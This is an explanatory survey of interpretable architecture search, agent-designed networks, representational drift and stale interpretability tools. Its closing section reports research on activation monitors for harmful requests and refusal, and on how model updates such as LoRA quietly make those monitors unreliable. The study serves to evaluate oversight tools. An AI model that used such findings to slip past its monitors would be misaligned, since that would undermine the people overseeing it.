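Li and King describe NASXNet's accuracy as on par with that of models that offer no explanation. That is fair for CIFAR-10 and the birds, where NASXNet is 0.9 points behind and would be in the Rashomon set at a tolerance of one point. But it is nearly two points behind on cars and 12 behind on CIFAR-100. The search improved accuracy over ProtoPNet by 1.3 to 3.2 points on three of the datasets, but the gain on CIFAR-100 is too small to mean much. NASXNet is also smaller, with 30 million parameters to ProtoPNet's 44 million.

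Only the last step of the model is readable. Li and King acknowledge that the network that extracts the features is still hard to understand, so a doctor would see that the model treats two patches as similar, but not whether that is because of colour, texture or a hair. They show examples of explanations but do not test whether these help people understand the network better. The clinic would also have trouble displaying the prototypes, because they are shown as pieces of training photographs, and privacy rules require the supplier to delete most of those photographs.

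### Interpretable networks in genomics

Genomics offers a better test of readability, because biologists already know some of what a good network should find. Proteins bind to DNA at short recurring patterns called motifs, and the first-layer filters of a network trained on DNA sequences often resemble these motifs. *Neural Architecture Search for Joint Optimization of Predictive Power and Biological Knowledge* (Zhang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) searches for architectures that minimise L + λK, where L is the prediction loss, K is the distance between known motifs and the filters that match them best, and λ is the weight on K.

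The researchers trained each of 216 architectures 20 times on simulated DNA and tried seven values of λ. Values of 0.1 and 1 gave networks that predicted well and had recognisable motifs. Smaller values made the motifs less recognisable, and larger ones made the predictions worse. The search tended to select filters 14 positions wide when prediction was weighted more heavily and 20 positions wide when readability was, probably because a wider filter can hold a whole motif.

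In a second experiment, the simulated sequences contained motifs for three proteins, but the search was rewarded for matching only two. The team compared 100 networks with the chosen architectures against 100 others with the same distribution of validation loss. The chosen ones recovered the third, hidden motif better, and the result held when a different motif was hidden. Of three networks with nearly equal test loss, one had learned the hidden motif almost exactly, one had learned it without its edges, and one had learned nothing recognisable. Someone choosing among them by accuracy could have drawn any of three conclusions about the biology.

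Later work led by the same researcher restricts the search space instead. *Interpretable neural architecture search and transfer learning* (Zhang, Lamson and colleagues, 2023) models how fast the gene-editing enzyme Cas9 cuts DNA. Each candidate network corresponds to a set of equations for the enzyme's movement between states, so its parts have a physical meaning by construction. The search scored candidates only on how well they predicted cutting rates. The best candidate performed about as well as conventional networks found by another search, with about 1/240 as many parameters.

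Readable models can be underspecified too. Networks with four, five and six enzyme states performed comparably on the laboratory data. Their explanations differed only mildly, as the larger networks mostly split one state into two successive states, but the data were not enough to determine how many steps the reaction has.

The restriction also helped the readable networks predict cutting in living cells, where they did better than conventional networks trained on the same data. The conventional networks were slightly more accurate on the laboratory measurements. To improve the predictions for living cells further, Zhang, Lamson and colleagues added a conventional network that adjusts the reaction rates. The combined system beat the best opaque predictors on two of three test sets, but readers can no longer tell from the equations why each adjustment was made.

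### Readability scores as proxies

A readability score is a proxy for human understanding, so a search may raise the score without making the network easier to understand. This risk is greater in a search than in ordinary measurement, because a score that tracks understanding across typical networks may stop tracking it among networks selected for high scores.

This objection applies to introspectability. Carmichael and colleagues call it a surrogate and acknowledge that someone with access to the model could inflate the score by adding parts that have no effect on the output. Their search also found networks with high scores whose predictions were no better than guessing. The clinic has only one pair of classes, so a high score would mean that referred and unreferred moles produce different average activations, but it would not show which patterns in a photograph caused that difference.

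The score has some practical use. When Carmichael and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the CIFAR-10 samples, a high-scoring network identified them better than a low-scoring one. However, the method for finding these errors compares activations using the same cosine distance that the search maximised. The experiment shows that separated classes are useful for debugging, but it does not show that a person understands the network.

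The hidden-motif experiment is stronger evidence because optimising a score based on known motifs also revealed a motif that the score did not reward. But the hidden motif was the same kind of pattern as the known ones, and the data were simulated, so the right answer was available. A score based on existing knowledge could also favour networks that confirm a mistaken belief.

Restricting the search space and training with sparse weights both avoid a score that the search could exploit. But restricting the search space guarantees only the network's structure, so a network with a prototype layer can still compare patches by criteria that no doctor would recognise.

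The supplier could keep one test of readability out of the search, as it does for accuracy. For example, doctors could study a few designs from the Pareto front and then predict how each would classify altered photographs. If their predictions were no better for the designs with high readability scores, the supplier would have no reason to give up any accuracy for a higher score.

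## Networks designed by language-model agents

A conventional search records a design and a score for each candidate. A language-model agent, a language model run in a loop with tools for reading files and executing code, can also write down a reason for each design. The clinic's supplier has an archive of 400 designs without such explanations. If it had used an agent, the archive might include a note that the winning network has a second branch "to compare the mole with the surrounding skin". The note alone would not show that the branch helps or that it helps for this reason.

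AI laboratories say they already use agents for much of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims are self-reported and cover research in general rather than architecture design.

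### One round of ASI-ARCH

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-ARCH, a system that designs linear-attention layers for language models. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while that of linear attention grows in proportion to the length. The search starts from DeltaNet, a linear-attention network designed by people. The agent can write any code, not just combine operations from a fixed list, as long as the code meets a few constraints. For example, no prediction may depend on later tokens.

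One round goes as follows:

1. The program draws a parent from the ten best designs so far, and four more designs for reference from those ranked 11 to 50.
2. It retrieves three entries from a knowledge base of about 150, which the team distilled from around 100 papers. It picks the entries that best match the weaknesses noted in earlier analyses.
3. A language model called the Researcher reads this material, writes the code for a new layer and writes a "motivation" for it.
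4. The program finds the five earlier motivations most similar to the new one, and another language model judges whether the design is really new. A further check looks for coding errors. Proposals that fail go back for revision.
5. The Engineer trains a network of 20 million parameters with the new layer on a billion tokens. If the run crashes, a debugging agent edits the code and tries again.
6. The program scores the trained network.
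7. A language model called the Analyzer reads the code, the motivation and the results, compares them with those of related designs, and writes an account of why the design did better or worse. Later rounds can draw on this account.

The score is:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + judge]

The two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and test accuracy, and σ maps each to the range from 0 to 1. The last term is a language model's rating of the design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty, on a scale of 1 to 10 converted to the range from 0 to 1. A three-point difference in this rating changes the fitness by 1/9, which could easily decide between two designs with similar results. The rating also gained influence as the search went on, because σ flattens for large improvements. Some designs may therefore have survived partly because a language model rated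 them elegant or novel.

The program also uses the written motivations to look for earlier versions of an idea, so the wording of a motivation could help determine whether a design gets trained.

### The 105 architectures

Xu and colleagues ran 1,773 of these experiments, and 1,350 of the designs passed the first set of filters. They retrained about 150 of those designs with 340 million parameters and call 105 state of the art, based on their own tests at that size. The listed baselines in those tests are DeltaNet and a later version, Gated DeltaNet. Some of the 105 share a name and have similar designs, so there are fewer than 105 distinct ideas.

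The team then trained five of the designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The best had an average accuracy of 52.01% over 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human-designed model. The weakest of the five reached 51.11%, below Mamba2. The five designs' average gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on the tests used during the search and 0.29 points on new ones. These differences are small, and the results give one figure per model, with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs.

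### A language model that defines the search space

In ASI-ARCH, language models both propose the designs and help choose among them. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, a system that separates the two jobs. A language model first proposes up to 160 complete networks, reading the results after each round. It then turns the best network into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each slot, which allows as many as 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations. Finally, a conventional evolutionary algorithm searches these combinations, testing up to 160.

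AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, in single runs. The seed alone beat the best published baseline on 10. On the Spherical task, the evolutionary search reduced the error from 45.1% to 38.7%, but on two other tasks it found nothing better than the seed. Jeong and colleagues conclude that language models find strong designs quickly and then level off, and that a conventional search can then improve on those designs. Weaker language models sometimes failed to write a usable search space.

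This division makes part of the result easier to explain. Each slot has a fixed list of alternatives, so the supplier could use the methods already applied to hyperparameters to measure how much each slot mattered. Those methods would not explain the scaffold, because the evolutionary search never varies the network's depth or the overall arrangement of its stages. To explain those choices, the supplier would have only the language model's earlier experiments and its summaries of them.

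### A genealogy of designs

*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for all the design work and keeps every result in a family tree. Each node is a complete architecture, and each link records the change that turned a parent into its child. An Idea Agent proposes the change and a Code Agent implements it.

To decide which branch to develop next, the program gives each design a family value:

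V(s) = average of the highest τ share of rewards among s and all its descendants

A design's reward depends mainly on its accuracy after short training. When τ is one half, a family's value is the average of the top half of its rewards. Suppose family A has rewards of 0.90, 0.88, 0.50 and 0.40, and family B has 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74. A's value is 0.89 and B's is 0.79, so the program develops A, although B has the higher overall average (0.77 compared with 0.67). The program can therefore keep developing a branch after several failed experiments. It also keeps the weaker branches and can return to them if the favoured one stops producing good designs.

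Yu and colleagues report test errors of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100, lower than those of the methods they compared against. For interpretability, the tree is more useful than a leaderboard because it also records changes that made a design worse. Some proposals remove a component thought to contribute little. If the child does as well as its parent, that is some evidence that the component was unnecessary. The evidence is weaker when the agent changed several things at once, or when a component helps only after longer training.

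### Whether a stated reason explains a design

An agent's written reason for a design could be wrong in at least three ways, and checking for each requires different evidence. The reason might describe the code incorrectly, it might not be why the agent proposed the design, or it might give the wrong cause for the network's performance.

Suppose an agent adds the second branch to the mole classifier, and accuracy rises from 0.890 to 0.900. The new network also has 30% more weights. The supplier investigates and finds the following.

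| Question | Evidence needed | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stated reason describe the design? | A comparison of the note with the code | The code has a second branch that covers a wider area of skin |
| What caused the agent to propose it? | Repeated proposals with parts of the prompt removed | 14 of 20 proposals have a second branch when the prompt includes a certain paper, and 3 of 20 when it does not |
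| What caused the higher accuracy? | Networks trained with and without the branch, equal in size, from several random starts | A network of the same size with one branch reaches 0.899 |

In this case the note describes the code correctly, but the paper in the prompt had a large influence on the proposal, and most of the gain came from the extra weights. In another case, an agent could copy an idea from a paper, invent a justification afterwards, and still be right about why the network performs well.

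Xu and colleagues do not test whether the motivations ASI-ARCH gives for its proposals reflect what led to them. In the main text, they describe the Researcher as producing the motivation and the code together, but the prompt instructs it to implement the design first and "only then provide the motivation". The prompt also requires a solid theoretical justification for every change, so the language model has to supply a reason whether or not one guided the code. The reasons could still be true, since the model may have worked them out before it wrote anything.

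The team also had a language model classify where each component of the designs came from. It attributed 51.7% to the knowledge base, 38.2% to earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. These figures are based on how the finished designs look, so a component that resembles a retrieved paper may have come from the designing model's training, which probably included many of the same papers. Removing the paper's entry from the prompt and sampling new proposals would help to distinguish these two sources.

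There is more evidence about performance, but it is still indirect. The Analyzer compares each design with its parent and siblings, which Xu and colleagues describe as approximating an ablation study without more controlled runs. These related designs may differ in several components, and many of the differences in their scores will be noise. The small networks answer 500 questions per test, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, DeltaNet scored 29.6% and Gated DeltaNet 28.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The Analyzer is nevertheless instructed to explain the precise mechanism behind each improvement or decline.

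A better test of the lessons is to apply them to other networks. The system summarised its 105 best designs as general rules about routing, gating (learned switches that control how much of a signal passes) and stability, then used these rules to modify three other kinds of network. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. These gains give the rules some support, especially for GLA, which is closely related to DeltaNet. But the team reports one selected variant of each kind and did not compare these with variants the same agent wrote without the rules.

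Even a controlled ablation would show only that a component helps, not why. To test the claim about surrounding skin, the supplier could blank out that skin in the photographs and see whether the two-branch network loses its advantage.

### Familiar proposals

If an agent tends to propose the same components whatever the task, its proposals are weak evidence that the task needs those components. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* that language models' proposals cluster around patterns common in their training data. Their system, LLMasTool, extracts more than 1,400 modules from public code, then has an algorithm choose the general direction of each change and a language model fill in the details.

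One experiment allowed only one kind of change, replacing one module with another. The starting network had an accuracy of 24.21% on ImageNet-100 after one pass over the data. A search of 100 designs reached 29.98% when the language model chose where to make each replacement and which of eight sampled modules to use, and 35.58% when the program made both choices at random. The language model set the hyperparameters in both cases. In a version of the full system that relied more on the language model's judgement, accuracy did not rise consistently with the size of the language model. It was 35.52% with 4 billion parameters, 36.75% with 8 billion and 34.52% with 32 billion.

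These results show that more random choice helped, which is only indirect evidence of clustering. Yoshimura and colleagues call the search process highly stochastic, yet this comparison gives only one result per arrangement. All the language models came from the Qwen3 family, so the most capable current models might behave differently. The advantage of limiting the language model's role persisted with longer training. After 100 passes over the data, free code generation reached 74.96% and the guided system reached 81.00%, although the two also differed in how they represented architectures.

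ASI-ARCH's designs show a similar pattern. Its best architectures relied more on gating and convolutions than its other designs did, and rarely used unusual mechanisms such as those inspired by physics. Selection could explain the pattern here, since familiar components may work better. An agent's habits would be easier to see in its proposals before any were trained.

### The analysis of 10,469 experiments

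*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, a single-author preprint from March 2026, examines whether agents search among architectures or mostly tune hyperparameters. Over 27 days, two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. In a variance decomposition, architecture accounted for 94% of the differences in performance and hyperparameters for 6%.

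"Architecture" here means only the combination of a backbone (an existing, frozen network that converts video frames into features) and an encoder that processes those features over time. The backbone matters far more. Among experiments with the best backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance. The 94% therefore mostly reflects which ready-made network the agents picked, and is little evidence of their ability to invent new layers.

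The figure also depends on which experiments the analysis includes. It comes from 838 runs in 12 groups of very unequal size, all completed after the author had fixed several bugs. With ten runs in each group, the share fell to 50%. A second collision dataset gave 75%, but from only 31 runs, which used randomly chosen configurations instead of an agent's proposals. The author is affiliated with Orze, the project whose software ran the experiments.

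The bugs show why an agent's stated reasons for a design may be unreliable. Three of them silently changed the set-up of about 8,975 experiments. For a time the software ignored the loss function that the agents had specified, and it always averaged the features over time even when the configuration called for a learned weighting. An agent that credited a good result to its choice of loss would have been wrong if the network was trained without that loss. The agents could read the configurations and the scores but could not confirm that the code followed the configurations, and people eventually found the faults. The supplier would need to check that the network it trained is the one the agent described before relying on the agent's reasons for the design.

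## What happens to internal features when a network keeps learning

The supplier keeps changing the network's weights every month, whether a conventional search or a language-model agent chose the clinic's architecture. These updates can affect the network's internal features in three ways that people often confuse.

- Forgetting is a loss of performance. If accuracy on January's photographs falls from 90% to 84% after the June update, the network has forgotten something.
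- Representational drift is a change of encoding. January's photographs produce different activations in June, even if every referral stays the same.
- Loss of capacity means that a feature has less of a dimension to itself than before, so later layers can't read it as cleanly.

Forgetting can be severe. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a language model new facts and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% after fine-tuning with LoRA, and by 11% when they updated only a small part of a special memory layer. The model learned the new facts equally well with this last method.

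### Drift without forgetting

Suppose a two-neuron layer stores the feature "ragged border" as the vector (1, 0), and the next layer reads it by taking the dot product with (1, 0), which gives 1. If an update turns both vectors to (0, 1), the dot product is still 1 and the network makes the same prediction. However, an analyst who looked for the feature in its old direction would no longer find it.

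In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) found that a trained network's activations changed as it learned new tasks, even though it still performed the old ones well. They taught a recurrent network, which carries its activations forward from one moment to the next, 18 short tasks in sequence, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus. They used replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. After each stage of training, accuracy on each task learned so far was almost always at least 95%. But when they ran the same trials of an early task through the versions of the network furthest apart in training, the activations had a correlation of only 0.59. The neurons' average activity was a little more stable (0.63), and the timing of each neuron's activity was much less stable (0.43).

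Representations also drift in animal brains. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings in which individual neurons gradually change what they respond to over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. The paper uses "representational drift" only for changes like these, which leave performance intact, though other papers use it for any change of encoding.

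A steady accuracy chart is therefore no evidence that the clinic's network still encodes moles as it did in January.

### Overlap, fading and misaligned readout

Masip and colleagues attribute forgetting to changes in individual feature vectors. An update can rotate a vector or change its length. If it rotates towards another feature's vector, the two overlap more and both features lose capacity. If it shrinks, which they call fading, it loses capacity to any features it overlaps with. Even when capacity is unaffected, later layers may still be tuned to the old direction or length, so the readout is misaligned.

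The earlier example of three mole features stored 120 degrees apart in two dimensions shows the difference. The last column of the table gives the result when a later layer applies its original readout for "asymmetrical" to a mole with only that feature.

| Change | Capacity of "asymmetrical" | Capacity of "ragged border" | Capacity of "several colours" | Old readout of "asymmetrical" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
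| None | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| "Ragged border" moves to 30 degrees from "asymmetrical" | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| "Asymmetrical" shrinks to half its length | 1/3 | 16/21 | 16/21 | 1/2 |
| All three vectors rotate by 90 degrees | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

When "ragged border" moves, the squared overlaps of "asymmetrical" with the other two features become 3/4 and 1/4, so the capacity of "asymmetrical" is 1 / (1 + 3/4 + 1/4) = 1/2. The old readout still gives 1 for a mole that is only asymmetrical, but it now also gives 0.87 for one that has only a ragged border.

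When "asymmetrical" shrinks instead, its capacity falls to 1/3 and the capacities of the other two features rise, because a shorter vector interferes with them less. If it were at right angles to both, its capacity would stay at 1 at any nonzero length.

In the last row, no feature has lost capacity, but the old readout misses asymmetry completely and responds to "several colours" instead. The supplier could repair this by rotating the readout too. However, no later layer can fully undo a loss of capacity, because the layer's activations no longer separate the features as well.

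### The feature-reader model

To find out when training causes these changes, Masip and colleagues analyse a model simple enough to solve. It receives the strength fᵢ of each feature, stores the features as vectors φᵢ, and produces its output with a readout vector w:

ŷ = w · Σᵢ fᵢφᵢ

The model first learns task A and then trains on task B with a new readout. On average, each training step on task B changes a feature vector by:

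Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼsᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

Here η is the learning rate and w is the readout for task B. The other terms describe the features in task B:

- γⱼ = w · φⱼ is how strongly the readout relies on feature j.
- sᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ, which is large when features i and j are often present together.
- βᵢ is the average of y·fᵢ, where y is the correct output. It measures how well feature i predicts the answer.

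The expression in brackets is the model's average error on task B, weighted by how strongly feature i is present. The feature's vector moves away from the new readout if the output tends to be too high when the feature is present, and towards it if the output tends to be too low. No term in the formula involves task A, so the update doesn't depend on whether the old readout still works.

Suppose "ragged border" is stored as (1, 0), and the supplier starts training the network to grade rashes with the readout (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, suppose every rash photograph has a ragged border at strength 1 and no other feature, and the correct output is 0. The expression in brackets is then 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the vector to (0.964, −0.048), which is slightly shorter and about 3 degrees from its original direction. If the new readout stayed fixed, the vector would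 eventually settle at (0.64, −0.48), at right angles to that readout. The old mole readout, (1, 0), would then register a ragged border at 64% of its former strength.

A second rash readout in a different direction would make this worse. In two dimensions, no vector is at right angles to both readouts, so the feature would shrink to zero. In Masip and colleagues' simulations, features lost more capacity when more readouts used the same layer, which is consistent with this reasoning.

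In the best case, the two tasks have no features in common. A feature of task A is then never present in task B, so the expression in brackets is zero and the feature's vector doesn't move, although weight decay can still shrink it because it acts on weights whether or not the new task uses them. The formula predicts the largest changes when the tasks share features but give them conflicting roles, as when redness counts towards a referral for moles and against one for rashes.

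The simulations used 80 features in 20 dimensions and five tasks in sequence. Tasks with no shared features caused almost no forgetting in the basic model. When the tasks shared all their features, the model lost an average of 33% of its original performance if the features had opposite roles and 36% if the old features were uninformative for the new task. Masip and colleagues attribute the slightly larger loss for uninformative features to the lack of any training pressure to preserve features that don't help with the new task.

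Even when the shared features had the same roles in every task, the performance loss was 21%. Fitting a new readout recovered almost all of it, because the features had grown longer and the old readout was still set for shorter ones. The network had forgotten in the sense that it performed worse, but it still contained the information.

Separate features gave less protection against forgetting in deeper networks. With more layers before the readout, features shared between tasks lost most of their capacity, and even tasks with no shared features caused some forgetting. In a deep network, a feature's vector depends on the weights of every earlier layer, so updating any of those weights can change the vector.

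The model also suggests a particular risk if the clinic adds a third answer, "urgent referral". The new answer would share an output layer with the old ones, and the correct score for both old answers would be zero on every urgent photograph, so training on those photographs would push any features they contain away from the old readouts. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, this push is strong only when the network gives an old answer a substantial probability.

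### The vision transformer trained on Split CIFAR-10

Masip and colleagues then looked for these changes in a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, beginning with dogs and trucks, and trained the network on the tasks in sequence, repeating the training with four random seeds. Each task had its own output layer. They followed features across the five versions of the network with a crosscoder, which gives all the versions a shared dictionary of features. For each task, they tracked the five features that best predicted the answer and that the output layer relied on most.

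Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned later ones. The overlap between the tracked features stayed largely stable, but their vectors became shorter after the network moved on to other tasks, so this fading looked like the main cause of forgetting.

To check whether misalignment was responsible instead, the researchers built a new output layer for each old task from the features' current vectors, giving each feature its original importance. If the vectors had only turned, this should have restored the accuracy. The new layers restored it only for the first task, which shared features with the second, and barely helped the others.

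This supports fading as the explanation, but a crosscoder only approximates the network's features, so the repaired output layer could have failed because the crosscoder missed something. Training a new classifier on the final activations would test more directly whether the information was still there. The researchers call their results preliminary and have not checked how much they depend on the particular crosscoder.

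Two further results suggest that fading may not dominate everywhere. Earlier layers gained capacity as training went on. In a repeat of the experiment with one output layer for all ten classes, vector lengths fell less sharply and overlap became more of a problem. The clinic's network also has one output layer for its two answers, so its features may not fade in the same way.

Many of the tracked features responded to backgrounds, such as asphalt or grass, which appeared in the images of every task. The model predicts that shared features like these will degrade most. In the clinic's photographs, features that respond to ordinary skin and rulers might also be shared across tasks.

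### Weak features and overlap

In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap between features causes forgetting, using artificial data for which they knew the true features. A fixed random network turned each combination of features into an input, and a second one assigned its label. They trained a classifier on a sequence of tasks with replay. At intervals, they gave the classifier inputs containing a single feature and recorded the length of the resulting vector and how much the other features overlapped with it.

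Features that were present less often overlapped more, as expected from earlier toy models of superposition. Overlap generally grew over the sequence of tasks, dipping briefly whenever a new task began. The features that shrank fastest were both weak and heavily overlapped. Strong features largely kept their strength even when they shared their directions with many others.

This fits the capacity formula, in which a short vector loses the most from overlap. The tasks here shared no features, which is the best case in the feature-reader model, yet old features still changed. One likely reason is that all features passed through the same encoder weights, although replay also kept old features in training.

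The study measured the lengths of vectors but did not relate them to accuracy, so a feature that shrank may not have caused any mistakes. The equation the researchers fitted to the shrinking also varied between runs, though its main pattern was stable. The results tentatively suggest that, in clinical use, a faint sign of a rare condition is at more risk than a common, strongly encoded one.

### How the method of protection shapes drift

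Methods for preventing forgetting differ in what they keep fixed. Van der Veldt and colleagues predicted that methods that restrict changes to the weights would also suppress drift, while replay would permit it. With replay, later layers can adjust to changes in earlier ones, so the network still performs old tasks even though their encoding changes.

Si and Qin tested the prediction on a ResNet-18 image classifier that learned 100 classes in 20 tasks. After each task, they ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network and compared the activations. They trained ten networks for each condition.

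| Method | What it protects | Encoding of the first task | Learning of later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | Changes as the network forgets | Good |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Weights that mattered for earlier tasks | Almost frozen | Poor |
| Learning without Forgetting | The old network's outputs on new images | Drifts at an intermediate rate | Continues |
| Replay | Performance on stored examples | Drifts steadily | Good |

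Replay preserved performance on the earlier tasks best, despite the drift. Later layers drifted faster than early ones. The network still grouped images of the same class together, and the similarities between images were much more stable than the activations for individual images. An explanation such as "the network treats these moles as alike" may therefore stay accurate for longer than one that depends on a particular direction in activation space.

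The comparison does not show that EWC necessarily freezes a network. Si and Qin used only one, very strong setting, and did not match the methods on how well the networks retained old tasks or learned new ones. They also gave the network the task's identity in every test.

A second experiment avoids some of these problems by changing only one thing. Si and Qin kept replay and added a penalty for moving the first task's activations away from their original values. As they increased the penalty, the activations drifted less and accuracy on the first task held steady, but the network got worse at learning new tasks.

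This is good evidence that suppressing drift can impair learning, but weaker evidence that drift itself helps. The penalty may have blocked useful changes to the weights, and drift may be only a side effect of those changes. Van der Veldt and colleagues also regard drift as a by-product. Si and Qin acknowledge that another way of anchoring the activations might impair learning less.

### A stable encoding and the ability to learn

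The supplier therefore faces a conflict. Explanations of the network's features last longest if the encoding of those features stays fixed, but learning from a new camera or a new group of patients may require changing it. The conflict's severity depends on how much of the encoding has to stay fixed.

*From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of limiting feature drift in language models. Both use a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model as a fixed dictionary, and penalise a feature only when it drifts beyond a set allowance. One version stores only a short list of scores from earlier tasks and lets features relevant to the current task move more freely. The other stores activations from 200 examples of each earlier task and limits how far any feature can move on those examples.

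The table gives their results for Gemma-2 9B on eight varied tasks. Retention is the average share of a task's original score that the model kept to the end, and learning is the average score immediately after training on each task.

| Method | Retention | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.693 | 0.564 |
| EWC, chosen setting | 0.896 | 0.584 |
| EWC, very strong setting | 0.991 | 0.412 |
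| Limits on features, no stored examples | 0.932 | 0.580 |
| Limits on features, stored activations | 0.970 | 0.570 |

EWC achieved nearly perfect retention but greatly reduced learning. Limiting the drift of features achieved almost the same retention with little loss of learning. On a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, the version of this method that used stored activations raised retention from 0.745 to 0.926 and left learning almost unchanged (0.662, compared with 0.667 without protection).

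Ning and colleagues attribute the difference to neurons that serve many purposes. They estimate that protecting the neurons important for one task restricts another task's features 91–96% as much as the first task's own, compared with 43–61% when features are protected instead. Their evidence is consistent with this explanation, but they measured the restriction with the same dictionary their method uses, which may favour the method. The strong EWC result comes from a single run, and the version without stored examples outperformed the chosen EWC setting overall only by a margin within the variation between runs.

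SAGA, the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, 2026), is more selective still. After each task, it trains a small autoencoder on the activations of stored images. For each image, it finds the few directions of change to which the autoencoder is most sensitive. Later training penalizes changes to the image's activations only in those directions.

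SAGA, combined with replay and records kept from every earlier task, beat the best conventional method by 3 to 12 percentage points on three image datasets. Those experiments used a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, and results for networks trained from scratch were more mixed. SAGA also used more memory than the other methods because of the extra records. Forgetting was still substantial, with accuracy on a CIFAR-100 task falling by an average of 24 points from its peak.

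These results suggest that a network can keep much of its encoding stable and still learn, so the conflict is less severe than Si and Qin's experiment implies on its own. But both methods are designed to preserve performance, and neither guarantees that an analyst's labels will still describe the features correctly. Ning and colleagues let every feature move somewhat, and Faber and colleagues do not assume that the directions they protect correspond to concepts.

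The supplier could instead protect only the features that the doctors' explanations depend on, such as "ragged border", and let the rest change. None of these experiments tested that approach. It would require a dictionary in which "ragged border" is a single reliable entry, which is hard to guarantee given the faults of sparse autoencoders.

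## Whether an explanation remains valid after an update

Suppose the supplier gave the doctors an explanation of the mole classifier in January, and the network has trained on new photographs every month since. The explanation may now be stale, meaning that it is no longer valid because the model has changed. A tool such as a probe can become stale in the same way. Steady accuracy doesn't rule out staleness, because a network's features can drift while its accuracy stays the same.

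### Four kinds of staleness

Probes, SAE dictionaries, circuits and attributions depend on different aspects of a network, so an update can invalidate one and leave the others valid.

- A probe is stale when it no longer separates inputs that have a property from inputs that don't.
- An SAE dictionary can fail in three ways, which Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, treat separately. The SAE may rebuild the activations badly, single entries may stop responding to what their labels describe, or switching an entry off may no longer have its expected effect.
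- A circuit is stale when the listed parts no longer perform the task, or when a new search would list different parts.
- An attribution is stale when the same input would now get different scores.

Suppose a layer stores "ragged border" as (1, 0) and "several colours" as (0, 1), and the output layer adds the two to get the referral score. One update might rotate both the layer's vectors and the output weights by 90 degrees. Another might leave the layer unchanged but set the output weight on "ragged border" to zero.

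| | Layer and output weights turn together | Output ignores "ragged border" |
|---|---|---|
| Referral scores | Unchanged | Changed |
| Probe for "ragged border" | Stale | Valid |
| Dictionary entry "ragged border" | Stale | Still responds, but switching it off has no effect |
| Circuit from border to referral | Valid if it lists layers, stale if it lists neurons | Stale |
| Attribution to pixels | Valid | Stale |

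The pixel attributions remain valid after the first update because the score is still the same function of the photograph. The second update would worry a doctor more, but a supplier that checked only its probes would not detect it.

### How researchers train and test a probe

Most probes are logistic regressions. A researcher runs labelled inputs through the model, records the activations h at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for inputs with the property and close to 0 for the rest. The logistic function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model's own weights.

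An activation monitor is a probe that a developer runs while the model is in use, for instance to flag a harmful request before the model answers. It needs little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. The developer fits the monitor to one version of the model and often leaves it in place when the model changes.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested what happens then. The study used two open language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four monitors:

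- harmfulness, for requests that people had labelled harmful;
- privacy, for text containing personal information;
- refusal, for telling truly unsafe requests from safe ones that merely look unsafe;
- high stakes, for pairs of artificial prompts on the same topics.

Each monitor had up to 1,000 examples, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Duan trained five probes on different subsamples at each of six layers, then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantisation. Three were LoRA adapters, trained for general instructions, safety and privacy, and three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

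Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe is one test cell. Three quantised versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520 of the planned 2,880 cells. Each cell's score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random input with the property above a random input without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Duan called a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more a large drop and treated a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

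| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
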